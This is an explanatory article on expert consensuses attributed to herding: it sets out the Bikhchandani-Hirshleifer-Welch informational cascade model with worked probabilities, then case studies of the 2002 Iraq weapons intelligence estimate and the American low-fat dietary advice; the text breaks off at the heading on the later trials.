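# Expert consensuses later judged to be products of herding

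## How experts can agree without each weighing the evidence

An expert consensus is the agreement of most recognised experts on a particular claim at a particular time. Governments, courts and ordinary readers rely on such agreements because they can seldom check the evidence themselves and expect specialists to catch one another's mistakes. Specialists can do this only if they examine the evidence themselves. Critics say too few did in some well-known cases, such as when American intelligence agencies concluded in 2002 that Iraq held weapons of mass destruction, or when macroeconomists before the 2008 crisis assumed the economy had become stable.

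Experts are usually said to be herding when they agree because they follow one another's conclusions, or fear to depart from them, rather than because each has weighed the evidence. Economists often use "herd" more loosely, for any series of people who end up acting alike, whatever the reason. Any agreement among experts could instead arise because they have all seen the same evidence, which may itself be misleading.

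Two experts are independent when, given the truth, knowing one's error doesn't help you predict the other's. Herding destroys independence, but so can shared misleading evidence. Two radiologists working in separate rooms will tend to make the same mistake if they read the same scan from a faulty machine, though neither has copied the other. In either case, two opinions give an outsider little more evidence than one. When experts have herded, some of them hold evidence or doubts that never reached the common view, and asking each in private might recover these. If the experts instead share misleading evidence, they will give the same answer in private, and only new evidence helps.

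### Wrong and herded are separate questions

People rarely look for herding in a consensus that turned out to be right, so they tend to criticize error and herding as if they were the same thing. Yet experts have reached both correct and mistaken consensuses, with herding and without it.

Experts who copy one another can be right or wrong, and so can experts who don't. For decades surgeons removed children's tonsils more or less routinely, though the operation was mostly unnecessary. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) attributes the practice to doctors copying other doctors, so this consensus was wrong and probably herded. The paper also points out that very few of the people who believe, correctly, that the earth is round have examined the evidence. Before 1938, zoologists agreed that the coelacanth,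 a large fish, had died out with the dinosaurs, because the fossils they all knew of stopped there. A trawler then caught one off South Africa, which proved them wrong, but they had not needed to copy one another to reach the same mistaken conclusion. By about 1910 most physicists and chemists correctly accepted that atoms exist, and their agreement rested largely on independent evidence, since several unrelated ways of counting molecules had given nearly the same number.

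An error is therefore weak evidence of herding. Herding makes agreement weaker evidence than the number of people who agree would suggest, but it doesn't show that their conclusion is false. An outsider has to judge the conclusion by what the first few experts knew. Some deference is normal in a large science, since even physicists, as Bikhchandani and his co-authors note, cannot each examine the evidence for every major theory.

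### The cascade model

"A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades" (1992) describes how people can herd without being cowardly or stupid. In an informational cascade, each person sees what earlier people chose and reasonably ignores their own evidence, so later choices add no information.

In a simple model, people take turns choosing between two answers, A and B, that are equally likely to be right at the outset. Each person has one private piece of evidence, which economists call a signal. Each signal is right 60% of the time, and the errors are independent. People see the earlier choices but not the earlier signals. They all reason correctly, want only to be right, and gain nothing by fitting in. Anyone whose information favors neither answer tosses a coin.

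Suppose the right answer is A.

The first person has nothing but a signal and follows it, so she is right 60% of the time. The second can work out her signal from her choice. If his own signal agrees with it, he makes the same choice. If his disagrees, the two cancel and he tosses the coin. After two people there are three possible records:

- Both chose A. This happens with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + ½ × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48.
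- Both chose B. This happens with probability 0.4 × 0.4 + ½ × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.28.
- They split, with the remaining probability of 0.24.

Suppose the third person sees two Bs while her own signal points to A. She knows that two Bs come up 48% of the time if B is right and 28% of the time if A is right, which gives odds of 12 to 7 for B. Her own signal gives odds of 3 to 2 for A. Combining them gives odds of 8 to 7 for B, or a probability of about 53%. So she picks B despite her own signal, and she is correct to do so given what she can see.

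The fourth person knows that the third would have picked B whatever her signal was, so he learns nothing from her choice. He can learn only from the first two choices, as she did, so he also picks B whatever his own signal is, and so does everyone after him. Likewise, if the first two people pick A, everyone after them picks A. If the first two pick differently, their signals cancel out, the third person is in the same position as the first was, and the process starts again.

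Since a split only restarts it, the chance that the line ends up on the wrong answer is the chance of two Bs as a share of the two ways of settling: 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.48), or about 37%. For signals that are right with probability *p*, the general formula is

(2 − *p*)(1 − *p*) / 2(1 − *p* + *p*²).

One person acting alone on one signal would be wrong 40% of the time, so watching one another lowers the error rate by only three percentage points. If 101 such people had voted separately, the majority would have been wrong about 2% of the time.

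Together, the people in line have ample evidence, but almost none of it is used. On average, fewer than three people's signals affect the outcome. The outcome is settled after two people in 76% of cases, and it is still open after ten in fewer than one case in a thousand. It also depends heavily on the order of the signals. If they arrive as A, A, B, B, everyone chooses A, but if the same four arrive as B, B, A, A, everyone chooses B.

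Better evidence makes errors less common but doesn't eliminate them. The line still goes wrong in 19% of cases when signals are right 75% of the time, and in 6% when they are right 90% of the time. Giving the first speaker a slightly better signal can make the group less accurate. If hers is right 61% of the time and everyone else's 60%, the second person defers to her whatever his own signal, all the rest follow, and the group is wrong 39% of the time instead of 37%. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review published in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2024, mentions an old precaution against such deference. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, so that the junior members committed themselves before the most respected ones spoke.

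The exact figures depend on the assumption that a person whose information is balanced flips a coin. The review assumes instead that such a person follows their own signal, which makes early choices more revealing and lowers the chance of a wrong outcome to 31%. Even then, the public record never holds more than about two people's worth of evidence, however long the line.

### Why a cascade breaks easily

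Very little evidence is needed to unsettle a cascade, whether ten people or ten million have joined it, because everyone in the line can do the sum above and knows that the agreement rests on the first two choices. Suppose the line has settled on B, and someone publishes a report that favours A, of a kind that is right only 54% of the time. The report is weaker evidence than any one person's signal, but it lowers the odds for B enough that the next person whose own signal points to A will choose A. People are then using their own evidence again.

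Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much public evidence helps correct herding. If a thousand people decide in turn, each with a private signal that is right 75% of the time, the chance of ending on the right answer is 81% without public evidence. An average of one public release along the way raises it to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

A pure cascade can last for decades if nobody publishes anything that bears on the question, but it should not survive a run of good contrary studies. An agreement that does survive them needs another explanation. Later theory offers one by relaxing the assumption that people know how much copying has gone on. A review by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes a model by the economist Aislinn Bohren in which some people watch their predecessors and others don't, and in which people can misjudge the proportions. If they badly underestimate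 the copying, they mistake a growing majority for growing evidence. Their confidence then rises without limit, and the answer they settle on can be wrong.

Tonsillectomy shows how far the model can go in explaining a real profession. The operation spread without controlled studies to support it, and rates varied widely from place to place. In England in 1938, some regions had half the national average and others three times as much. By the late 1960s and the 1970s, surgeons in New England were operating six times as often as surgeons in Sweden. Investigators could find no cause for the English differences except local medical opinion. This pattern could have arisen because doctors in each district followed the first few to form a view, or because they had trained at the same hospital under the same teacher. The 1992 paper has no record of which doctors had watched which. Some kind of copying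 seems likely, but the specific mechanism is still a good guess.

### Experts publish reasons as well as verdicts

The people in the line see only one another's choices, whereas scientists also publish data, methods and arguments. This is the most serious objection to applying the model to scientists, and the theory itself supports it. If everyone can see all the earlier signals as well as the choices, the evidence accumulates and late arrivals almost surely get the answer right. Much the same holds if people can answer on a fine scale. An expert who says "70% likely" when she would otherwise have said "80%" reveals that her own evidence was discouraging, which a plain "yes" would have hidden. So the model fits a vote on a guideline or a signature on a joint statement far better than it fits a journal article with its data attached.

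How well publishing reasons protects against herding depends on who reads them. In practice, people pass on only some of their reasons, and they are least likely to pass on the ones they got from others. Bikhchandani and colleagues show in their review that a permanent wrong cascade is still possible when people share only some of their reasons. Hearing one predecessor's evidence is much like having somewhat better evidence of one's own, and people with better evidence still fall into cascades.

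The effort of weighing evidence matters more. If asking a predecessor why she chose as she did takes even a little effort, people eventually do better to copy her without asking. If gathering a signal also takes effort, the result is worse. In the simple two-answer model, only the first person gathers one, so the group is exactly as accurate as she is. For a working scientist, asking corresponds to spending an afternoon on the original article, and gathering a signal corresponds to spending months repeating the experiment. The review cites a 2009 study by Greenberg of the medical literature, in which unfounded claims spread through chains of citation as later authors relied on earlier descriptions of a finding. Claims can also change as they spread. *Cascading expert failure* (Murphy, 2022) recounts work on financial markets in which experts' rules of thumb lost their key qualifications as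 they passed from one person to the next.

The model's uniform 60% signals leave out the overwhelming evidence that sometimes exists. In theory, when signals can be arbitrarily strong, someone eventually arrives with evidence good enough to overrule the crowd, and the group settles on the truth. This may take a very long time, because such signals are rare and everyone else is copying in the meantime. Herding should therefore do the most damage in fields where a decisive test is slow, expensive or impossible, and little damage where any competent laboratory can settle the matter quickly.

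### What the experiments add

Experiments support the more modest half of the theory. The review by Bikhchandani and colleagues cites one in which professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade tended to follow other people's incorrect choices over their own signals, despite their experience in a market where errors lose money. An earlier draft of the review, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), also cites an experiment in which separate groups of people downloaded songs and could see what earlier members of their own group had chosen. The groups' song rankings resembled one another only slightly, which fits the model's prediction that outcomes depend on early accidents.

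Juanjuan Zhang's study of kidney transplants in the United States comes closer to expert judgement. The system offers each available kidney to patients in sequence, and each patient's doctor judges whether it is suitable. Zhang found strong evidence that patients treat earlier refusals as a sign of poor quality, which leads to more refusals and wastes usable kidneys during a severe shortage. The stakes are high and the doctors are trained, but like the people in the line, they learn that others refused and must guess why. None of these studies tests what happens in a field whose members have time to read each other's reasons, so we have to rely on the historical cases for that.

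### Other routes to the same agreement

The cascade is the best-understood form of herding, partly because it is the easiest to model. Another form is double counting, in which people treat several reports from one source as separate evidence. In reputational herding, an expert agrees with colleagues because being wrong alone would damage the expert's reputation more than being wrong together. Gatekeeping occurs when people who already hold the prevailing view control money, posts and journal space, so that dissenters' work goes undone or unread. Public alarm can also produce herding, when a frightening claim gains credibility through repetition alone and experts find it risky to contradict. Writers often call any of these "groupthink", though the psychologist Irving Janis used the term more narrowly, for a close-knit group's drive for agreement overriding its appraisal of the alternatives.

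Agreement reached by these routes also differs from a cascade in how it changes over time. Bikhchandani and colleagues observe that when penalties for dissent hold an agreement together, it becomes harder to break as more people join, whereas later joiners add nothing to a cascade's strength. An expert who privately doubts a view but fears for her career will not change her public position because of one modest contrary study. She may wait until enough of her colleagues have changed theirs.

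## Prewar Iraq weapons intelligence: one source counted as many

In October 2002, as Congress prepared to debate a war with Iraq, the American intelligence agencies produced a National Intelligence Estimate, which gives their joint judgement and records any dissents. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. After the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, investigators from the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found that nearly all of these judgements were wrong.

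| Weapons | What the agencies judged in October 2002 | Stated confidence | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq had restarted its program and would probably have a weapon within the decade, though not likely before 2007 to 2009 | Moderate | No attempt to restart the program after 1991 |
| Biological | Iraq had weapons and mobile plants to make more, in a program larger than before the 1991 Gulf War | High | Iraq apparently destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992; no sign of mobile plants |
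| Chemical | Iraq had resumed production and probably held 100 to 500 metric tons of agent | High | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991; no credible sign of production since |

The survey group did conclude that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, meant to resume chemical weapons work once the United Nations lifted its sanctions. The agencies were also right that Iraq had missiles that exceeded the UN's range limit. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) called them "dead wrong" on almost everything else. President George W. Bush had appointed the commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, to find out why they had been wrong. The report's Iraq chapter, *Case Study*, reconstructs how the agencies had come to agree.

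### From hypothesis to presumption

Analysts had good reasons to suspect Iraq. Its army had used poison gas in the war with Iran, and its officials had deceived UN inspectors for years. Analysts also remembered underestimating Iraq before. In November 1990 they judged that it was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they learned that it had been much closer than almost anyone expected. In 1995 Iraq's own declarations showed that analysts had badly underestimated its biological program too.

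The WMD Commission faulted analysts for coming to presume that Iraq still had hidden weapons, though it did not fault them for starting with that hypothesis. Analysts began to demand evidence that Iraq did *not* have weapons, which a secretive government can hardly supply, and some took contrary information as a sign that Iraq was hiding things well. The presumption also affected the search for new evidence. *Issues for the US Intelligence Community* (Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, 2005), a review that former senior intelligence officers wrote for the Director of Central Intelligence, found that the agencies collected information to fill gaps in their picture of the supposed programs rather than to learn whether the programs still existed.

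Up to this point, shared evidence explains the agreement well enough. Foreign intelligence services and outside observers knew the same history and could independently draw the same inference from it. But in the late 1990s, American analysts had concluded from that history only that Iraq could have biological weapons. By October 2002, largely because of one man's reports, they were stating with high confidence that Iraq had them.

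### One man behind a hundred reports

The source was an Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who had left the country and wanted asylum. He told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants to evade inspectors. The service would not let American officers question him, but it passed his accounts to Defense HUMINT, the Pentagon's human intelligence service. Defense HUMINT sent almost 100 reports from him to other agencies between January 2000 and September 2001. The CIA finally interviewed him in March 2004. By then it had travel records showing that he was outside Iraq when he claimed to have been working on the plants, and it concluded that he had made the story up.

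In the estimate, the agencies attributed their claims about the mobile plants to several sources. There were three besides Curveball, but each had supplied a single report. One came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted Saddam overthrown. Defense HUMINT had declared this man a fabricator in May 2002 but never withdrew his report, and analysts were using it again by July. Another source took back his story in 2003. Tracing the reports to their origins would have shown that nearly all of them came from Curveball.

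The fault extended beyond biological weapons. Kerr and colleagues found that clandestine reports on Iraq too often described the same source in different ways, so analysts believed they had more corroboration than they did. The President's daily intelligence brief had a similar effect, because a run of items on one topic looked to readers like mounting confirmation even when every item came from the same source.

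Double counting of this kind can greatly change a conclusion. Suppose a reader starts at even odds that the mobile plants exist, and a report of them is three times as likely if they exist as if they don't. One report raises the probability to 75%. Three reports from people whose errors are independent raise the odds to 27 to 1, or about 96%. Three reports from one man leave the probability close to 75%, because whatever made him lie in the first report would make him lie in the others.

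The agencies had procedures for testing a source, but each office thought another had applied them. Defense HUMINT saw its job as passing reports along and left it to analysts to decide whether Curveball was telling the truth. The analysts could judge only whether his story was technically plausible. It was, and American contractors who reproduced his design found that it worked. In the estimate, the agencies called him "credible", apparently meaning plausible, though a lay reader would have taken the word to mean reliable.

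In the autumn of 2002 a representative of the foreign service told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator. The division chief passed this on but thought it "no big deal" because he assumed the agencies had other reporting on the plants. That December one of his officers told a meeting at the CIA that the supposed corroboration showed only that Curveball had been to certain places, not that he knew of any weapons work there. A CIA analyst defended Curveball, and the official who had called the meeting deferred to her as the "master of the case". People in an information cascade likewise follow someone who seems to know more, but these officials could have asked one another for their reasons, and a few did.

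Foreign services' belief in mobile plants was not independent support either. At least one other service was receiving Curveball's reports, and at a meeting in 2001 all the services present judged the core of his story reliable. The political scientist Robert Jervis records in *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006) that President Jacques Chirac of France remarked before the war that intelligence services "intoxicate each other".

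### How the qualifications dropped out

Analysts were at first careful about Curveball. In December 2000 they wrote that credible reporting "from a single source" suggested that Iraq had produced biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. By October 2001 CIA analysts, still relying on him, judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents. In September 2002, within weeks of the October estimate, George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, told senators that "we know" Iraq had developed mobile production plants.

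The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's July 2004 report found that analysts had built new assessments on earlier ones without carrying the uncertainties forward, which it called "layering". If a conclusion depends on three judgements, each with an 80% chance of being right provided the ones before it are, there is only a 51% chance that all three are right. An analyst who treats the first two as settled will put that chance at 80%.

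The agencies' working habits encouraged layering. Jervis noted in *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* that CIA analysts new to a subject began by reading their office's finished assessments instead of field reports. According to Kerr and colleagues, three drafters put the October estimate together in three weeks, mostly from earlier products. Those products were often the work of the same analysts who were helping to write the estimate.

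Layering also spread Curveball's influence to subjects he had said nothing about. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2011), Jervis reports that analysts of Iraq's chemical program apparently raised their estimates and became more certain of them because of Curveball's claims about biological weapons. He thinks the inference had some merit, since a government that ran one forbidden program would probably run others, and several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case. But they add up only if they are independent, and a reader who took the chemical and biological judgements as two signs of the same policy was counting Curveball's claims twice.

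### The aluminum tubes

The nuclear judgement depended mainly on Iraq's attempt to buy tubes of a high-strength aluminum alloy, which the agencies learned about in March 2001. They later obtained samples from an intercepted shipment. The CIA concluded that the tubes were for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the form of uranium that a bomb needs. Iraq said they were for rockets. Their alloy and dimensions matched those of the tubes in an 81-millimeter rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

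The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, also thought they were for rockets. Its Oak Ridge laboratory found that centrifuges made from such tubes could enrich uranium, but badly. A prototype that Iraq had built with German help before the Gulf War could do four to five times as much. To make one bomb a year from the tubes, Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges. It was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, and the department pointed out that no country seeking a bomb in secret had ever run so many. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with Energy.

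The CIA drew some of its confidence from the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the national authority on conventional weapons, which judged it "highly unlikely" that the tubes were for rockets. The center's two main rocket analysts reached that judgment without knowing the dimensions of Iraq's rocket, which the Energy Department had published in August 2001. A CIA officer proposed getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency turned him down in September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

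Once analysts had settled on centrifuges, they made other facts fit. They took the price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign of how much Iraq wanted the tubes, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for tubes with looser tolerances. They dismissed Iraq's explanation that the tubes were for rockets as a cover story and counted it as evidence for the nuclear theory. Iraq would have given that explanation whether the tubes were for rockets or centrifuges, so it was not evidence either way.

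The rocket explanation also did not easily explain why Iraq insisted on such exact specifications for tubes bought abroad. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq was accepting lower-quality tubes from its own factories for the same rockets. The investigators attributed this inconsistency largely to bureaucratic confusion and engineers' fear of their superiors. They found no evidence of a centrifuge design that used the tubes.

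In the estimate, every agency that took a position except the State Department's bureau agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, but they relied on different evidence. Most found the tubes compelling and gave little weight to reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but was persuaded by the uranium reports, together with some thin evidence about other purchases and personnel. A reader who counted agencies would have seen broad support without noticing that the supporters doubted one another's evidence.

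Energy, which was right about the tubes, may have had another reason to join the majority. Its representative at the drafting meetings denied any political pressure, but told the WMD Commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq wasn't rebuilding. A former senior intelligence officer thought that Energy's position had "made sense politically but not substantively". This is probably the closest thing to reputational herding in the commission's account.

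### Groupthink as an explanation

The Senate committee blamed "groupthink", meaning that analysts, collectors and managers all presumed Iraq had active weapons programs, and so took ambiguous evidence as proof and played down contrary evidence.

In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), Irving Janis studied small circles of policymakers, such as the advisers around President Kennedy who approved the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. He argued that a close-knit group's drive for agreement is most likely to override its judgement when members are under stress, cut off from outside advice and led by someone who has made his preference plain. Janis listed eight symptoms. Members feel invulnerable, assume they are morally right, explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They keep quiet about their doubts, mistake silence for agreement and pressure anyone who objects, and some shield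 the group from unwelcome information. Researchers have since found some of these symptoms in groups that decided well. The CIA had known of the theory for decades. A reviewer in its *Review Essence of Decision*, an internal document then classified secret, thought the book held vital lessons for intelligence.

Jervis thinks the label "groupthink" is wrong if taken literally, because no small, tightly knit group wrote the intelligence on Iraq. Much of it came from people working more or less alone, or from large groups with changing membership, and they argued fiercely about the tubes and about Iraq's drones. He accepts that the Senate committee was using the word loosely, for a general pressure to conform. But he says people often agree because they have good reasons to, and he suspects that intelligence successes show as much agreement as failures do. He allows that conformity may have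 been unthinking in this case but thinks nobody has shown that it was.

Jervis also doubts that better analysis would have produced the right answer. He argues that it would have made the agencies less certain, but they would still have thought that Iraq probably had weapons. He compares the evidence to a case good enough for a civil suit but not for a criminal conviction. Even the State Department's bureau said only that the evidence for a revived nuclear program was insufficient, not that there was no program. Saddam was obstructing inspectors at the risk of his own overthrow, which made little sense if he had nothing to hide. According to Jervis, nobody before the war, including its opponents and analysts in the Arab world, explained Saddam's motives in a way close to what investigators later accepted.

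Jervis accuses the inquiries, and above all the Senate committee, of the same faults they found in the analysts. The inquiries began with the knowledge that the estimate was wrong, looked for flaws that would explain the error, and tended to judge reasoning by whether its conclusion had turned out to be correct. He doubts that they would have criticized the same methods if American troops had found weapons. They also made few comparisons, for example with foreign services or American estimates from the Clinton years. Such comparisons could have shown whether the supposed causes were also present where the results were different.

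The WMD Commission is closer to Jervis than this suggests. It too called the starting hypothesis reasonable, and complained mainly that the agencies should have been "less wrong" and franker about what they didn't know. Jervis concedes that they were too certain and that analysts overestimated how many independent sources they had. He and the commission agree that analysts should have considered whether Saddam had given up his weapons. Britain's Iraq Inquiry, chaired by Sir John Chilcot, reported in 2016 that neither the country's Joint Intelligence Committee nor its policymakers had examined that possibility, and that the government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty. Jervis persuasively defends the general belief that Iraq had something to hide. The agencies' high confidence and their shift from "could have" to "has" are much harder to defend, and double counting and layering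 explain a good part of both.

### The dispute over political pressure

Many critics of the war believe that the agencies told the Bush administration what it wanted to hear. In July 2002 Richard Dearlove, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, returned from Washington convinced that "the intelligence and the facts were being fixed around the policy." Vice President Dick Cheney spoke about Iraq's weapons with a certainty that some officers found hard to question. One senior military intelligence officer reasoned that Cheney, given his position, had probably seen secret material that others had not. According to Jervis, Cheney had seen such material, but much of it was wrong.

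The WMD Commission found no evidence of political pressure, and the analysts it interviewed all denied changing a judgement because of such pressure. Their denials are weak evidence, since people who had given in might not admit it or even know it. Senate staff told Richard Kerr, the lead author of the review for the Director of Central Intelligence, that they couldn't find any analysts who felt pushed. He replied, "Maybe they are wiser than to come talk to you."

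Comparisons are more useful. Jervis, who had expected to find more politicization than he did, makes several. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had weapons programs. Some of them may have relied on Curveball, but they had no reason to please Washington. The CIA began to rely on Curveball in 2000 and formed its view of the tubes in 2001, before the pressure for war built up. Officials also pressed the agencies hard to find an alliance between Saddam and al-Qaeda, but the agencies maintained that there was none. Jervis thinks Dearlove's remark also concerned al-Qaeda, because British and American analysts hardly differed about the weapons.

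Paul Pillar, a former CIA officer, puts most of the blame on the leaders. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012) quotes his argument that the agencies thought Saddam unlikely to use weapons of mass destruction against the United States, or to give them to terrorists, unless the United States invaded. On this view, the administration had little need to bend the intelligence because it could ignore the parts it disliked. Kerr and colleagues leave open whether pressure affected the weapons analysis, but doubt that analysts would have abandoned such long-held judgements even without pressure.

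Pressure better explains why the agencies did not change their minds later. Jervis suspects that many analysts stopped examining the evidence carefully once they saw that war was coming. When one officer questioned the use of Curveball's claims in Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN in February 2003, his boss answered that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said.

### What could be seen before March 2003

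A pure cascade should break when good contrary evidence appears. Plenty appeared before the invasion, and analysts found a reason to discount each piece.

Some of the evidence against the weapons claims was years old. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programs, defected in 1995 and told his interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stocks. The public heard that he had said the programs were continuing. Jervis cannot explain why analysts gave Kamel's testimony so little weight, and notes that the later inquiries neglected it too. In 2001 two foreign intelligence services saw in satellite images that a wall blocked the route Curveball's trailers were supposed to take. American analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites.

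Policymakers who read the estimate could see that the State and Energy Departments dissented over the tubes. The CIA told them about the disagreement, but added that all the agencies agreed the tubes *could* serve in centrifuges. That was true, but it didn't show what Iraq wanted the tubes for.

Documents describing the supposed uranium sale reached the American embassy in Rome in October 2002. The State Department's intelligence bureau soon warned that they might be fake. For months the CIA didn't check them or mention the warning when policymakers asked about the sale. In January 2003 President Bush told Congress that Saddam had sought uranium in Africa, citing the British government. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, recognized the documents as forgeries as soon as it examined them. They contained forged signatures and wrong titles, and one mentioned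 a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. On March 7, 2003, the agency's director told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic and that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear program.

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. They found nothing at a site that the Americans thought was a key biological weapons facility, and saw the aluminum tubes in use as rocket parts. The inspectors may not yet have been to the right places, since Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence found that they had had time to follow up only half of the leads that Britain gave them. But CIA officials had already discounted an earlier UN team's failure to find the mobile plants, telling a senior policymaker that its "years of fruitless searches" showed how well Iraq had hidden them. Butler thought it odd that British intelligence took so little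 interest in the new inspectors' negative results. Neither the British nor the American agencies reassessed their judgements before the invasion.

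## The dietary-fat consensus: official advice before the decisive trials

In the late 1970s American officials began advising the whole population to eat less fat to prevent heart disease. In 1988 the Surgeon General, C. Everett Koop, said the science behind this advice was even more impressive than that behind his office's 1964 report on smoking. Large trials later failed to support much of the advice, and critics now cite it as a case of herding in medicine.

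The officials were making several claims at once:

- Eating too much fat of any kind causes heart disease.
- Eating saturated fat, the hard fat in meat, butter and cheese, causes heart disease.
- Eating cholesterol, which egg yolks contain in large amounts, causes heart disease.
- Everyone should eat less of these things, including people whose risk of heart disease is low.

The case against saturated fat has three steps: saturated fat raises blood cholesterol, the cholesterol clogs the arteries, and clogged arteries lead to heart attacks and early death. The science journalist Gary Taubes (2001), in *The Soft Science of Dietary Fat*, accepts that researchers had established each step by the 1970s. But nobody had shown that people who ate less saturated fat lived longer. The effect might shrink at each step until little was left. Eating less fat might also do harm in some other way, and whatever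 people ate instead of butter might be no better for them.

### How official advice spread

In 1953 Ancel Keys, a physiologist at the University of Minnesota, compared six countries and found more deaths from heart disease where people ate more fat. Jacob Yerushalmy and Herman Hilleboe repeated the comparison in 1957 with all 22 countries that had usable figures, and found only a "tenuous association". They also warned that people who keep repeating a suggestive finding soon consider it established, and then use it as a link in a supposed proof. Keys replied that they had counted forms of heart disease that had nothing to do with diet.

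Over the next three decades, five bodies endorsed some version of Keys's view.

| Year | Body | Advice | What it relied on | New evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | American Heart Association | People at high risk should replace saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat, as in many vegetable oils | A committee that included Keys | Work on how different fats affect blood cholesterol |
| 1977 | Senate nutrition committee | Everyone should get no more than 30% of calories from fat and 10% from saturated fat | The Heart Association's figures for men at high risk, and one Harvard nutritionist | None of its own |
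| 1980 | Department of Agriculture | Everyone should avoid too much fat | The same nutritionist, and a divided panel of specialists | A review of existing studies |
| 1984 | National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Everyone over the age of two should eat less fat | A panel led by an investigator from the main new trial | A trial of a cholesterol-lowering drug |
| 1988 | Surgeon General | Fat is the worst part of the American diet | The consensus that the others had announced | No decisive trial of the diet |

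In 1957 the American Heart Association had found too little evidence to recommend large changes in diet. *Diet and Fat*, by the *New York Times* columnist John Tierney (2007), repeats an argument from Taubes's book *Good Calories, Bad Calories* (2007) that the association changed its position because Keys and an ally had joined the committee, not because of new data. But the new committee also included Irvine Page and Frederick Stare, who had helped write the skeptical 1957 report. By then researchers had also singled out saturated fat as the kind that raises blood cholesterol. The committee told people at high risk to change their diets only under a doctor's supervision. In 1965 the association extended its advice to everyone.

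There was still little evidence that the diet prevented heart attacks. *Saturated Fat Restriction for Cardiovascular Disease Prevention* (Yamada, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) lists four randomized trials published by 1969, with about 1,700 participants in total, and some of them favored the diet. But in 1969 a National Heart Institute panel led by the cholesterol researcher Edward Ahrens concluded that nobody knew whether changing people's diets affected heart disease. NIH officials estimated in 1971 that a trial large enough to find out would cost $1 billion. They paid for several smaller studies instead, which would take about a decade.

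Politicians acted before the trial results were in. Senator George McGovern's committee on nutrition had spent years on malnutrition, and turned to overeating as that work wound down. After two days of hearings in 1976, it assigned Nick Mottern, a former newspaper reporter with no scientific training, to write national dietary goals. According to Taubes, Mottern relied almost entirely on Mark Hegsted, a Harvard nutritionist who knew his own view was extreme. Mottern took limits the Heart Association had set for high-risk men and applied them to the whole country.

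Carol Foreman, an assistant secretary of agriculture, wanted to turn the Senate committee's goals into official policy. The president of the National Academy of Sciences told her they were "nonsense", so she asked McGovern's staff whom to consult, and they recommended Hegsted. The department's 1980 guidelines largely matched the Senate committee's goals. Anyone who took this as confirmation was partly counting Hegsted's opinion twice, much as readers of the Iraq estimate had counted Curveball's claims several times. Hegsted did consult a panel of specialists. He recalled that they were "nowhere near unanimous on anything", though most supported something like the Senate goals.

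Three months later, the academy's own Food and Nutrition Board advised healthy Americans only to watch their weight. Reporters criticized the board for contradicting the Senate committee and the Department of Agriculture. Someone at the department then leaked that two of the board's members, including its chairman, consulted for food companies, and that industry donations paid for its work. The conflicts of interest were real, but because they discredited the board, its critics did not have to answer its argument. Hegsted defended the board years later.

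The NIH studies came out between 1980 and 1984. In four of them, researchers compared the diets of men living in the same place (Honolulu, Puerto Rico, Chicago or Framingham, Massachusetts) and found no sign that those who ate less fat had fewer heart attacks or lived longer. In a fifth, researchers persuaded men to eat less fat, stop smoking and treat their high blood pressure, but could not show that the diet helped. Each time, the investigators blamed flaws in their methods.

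The sixth study gave a positive result, but it tested a drug. The participants were middle-aged men with higher cholesterol than 95% of the population. Over seven years, 7.0% of those who took the drug had a heart attack, compared with 8.6% of those who took a placebo. The investigators concluded that lowering cholesterol by diet would work too, and that women, other age groups and people with less extreme cholesterol levels would also benefit.

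In December 1984 the NIH held a "consensus conference", at which a panel hears two days of testimony and then agrees on a statement. Basil Rifkind, a leader of the drug trial, chaired the planning committee, which chose his co-investigator Daniel Steinberg to lead the panel. A few skeptics objected that a drug and a diet might have different effects. The panel nevertheless declared that there was "no doubt" that low-fat diets would protect Americans. Michael Oliver, a British cardiologist and one of the skeptics, complained that the organizers had picked panelists who would predictably reach that conclusion.

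Koop was thus reporting a consensus that other bodies had already announced. After his 1988 report, his office began another, meant to bring together all the science on dietary fat. Four project officers worked on it in turn before the office gave up in 1999. Bill Harlan, an NIH official on the oversight committee, told Taubes that the office had started with "a preconceived opinion of the conclusions".

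### What the trials found

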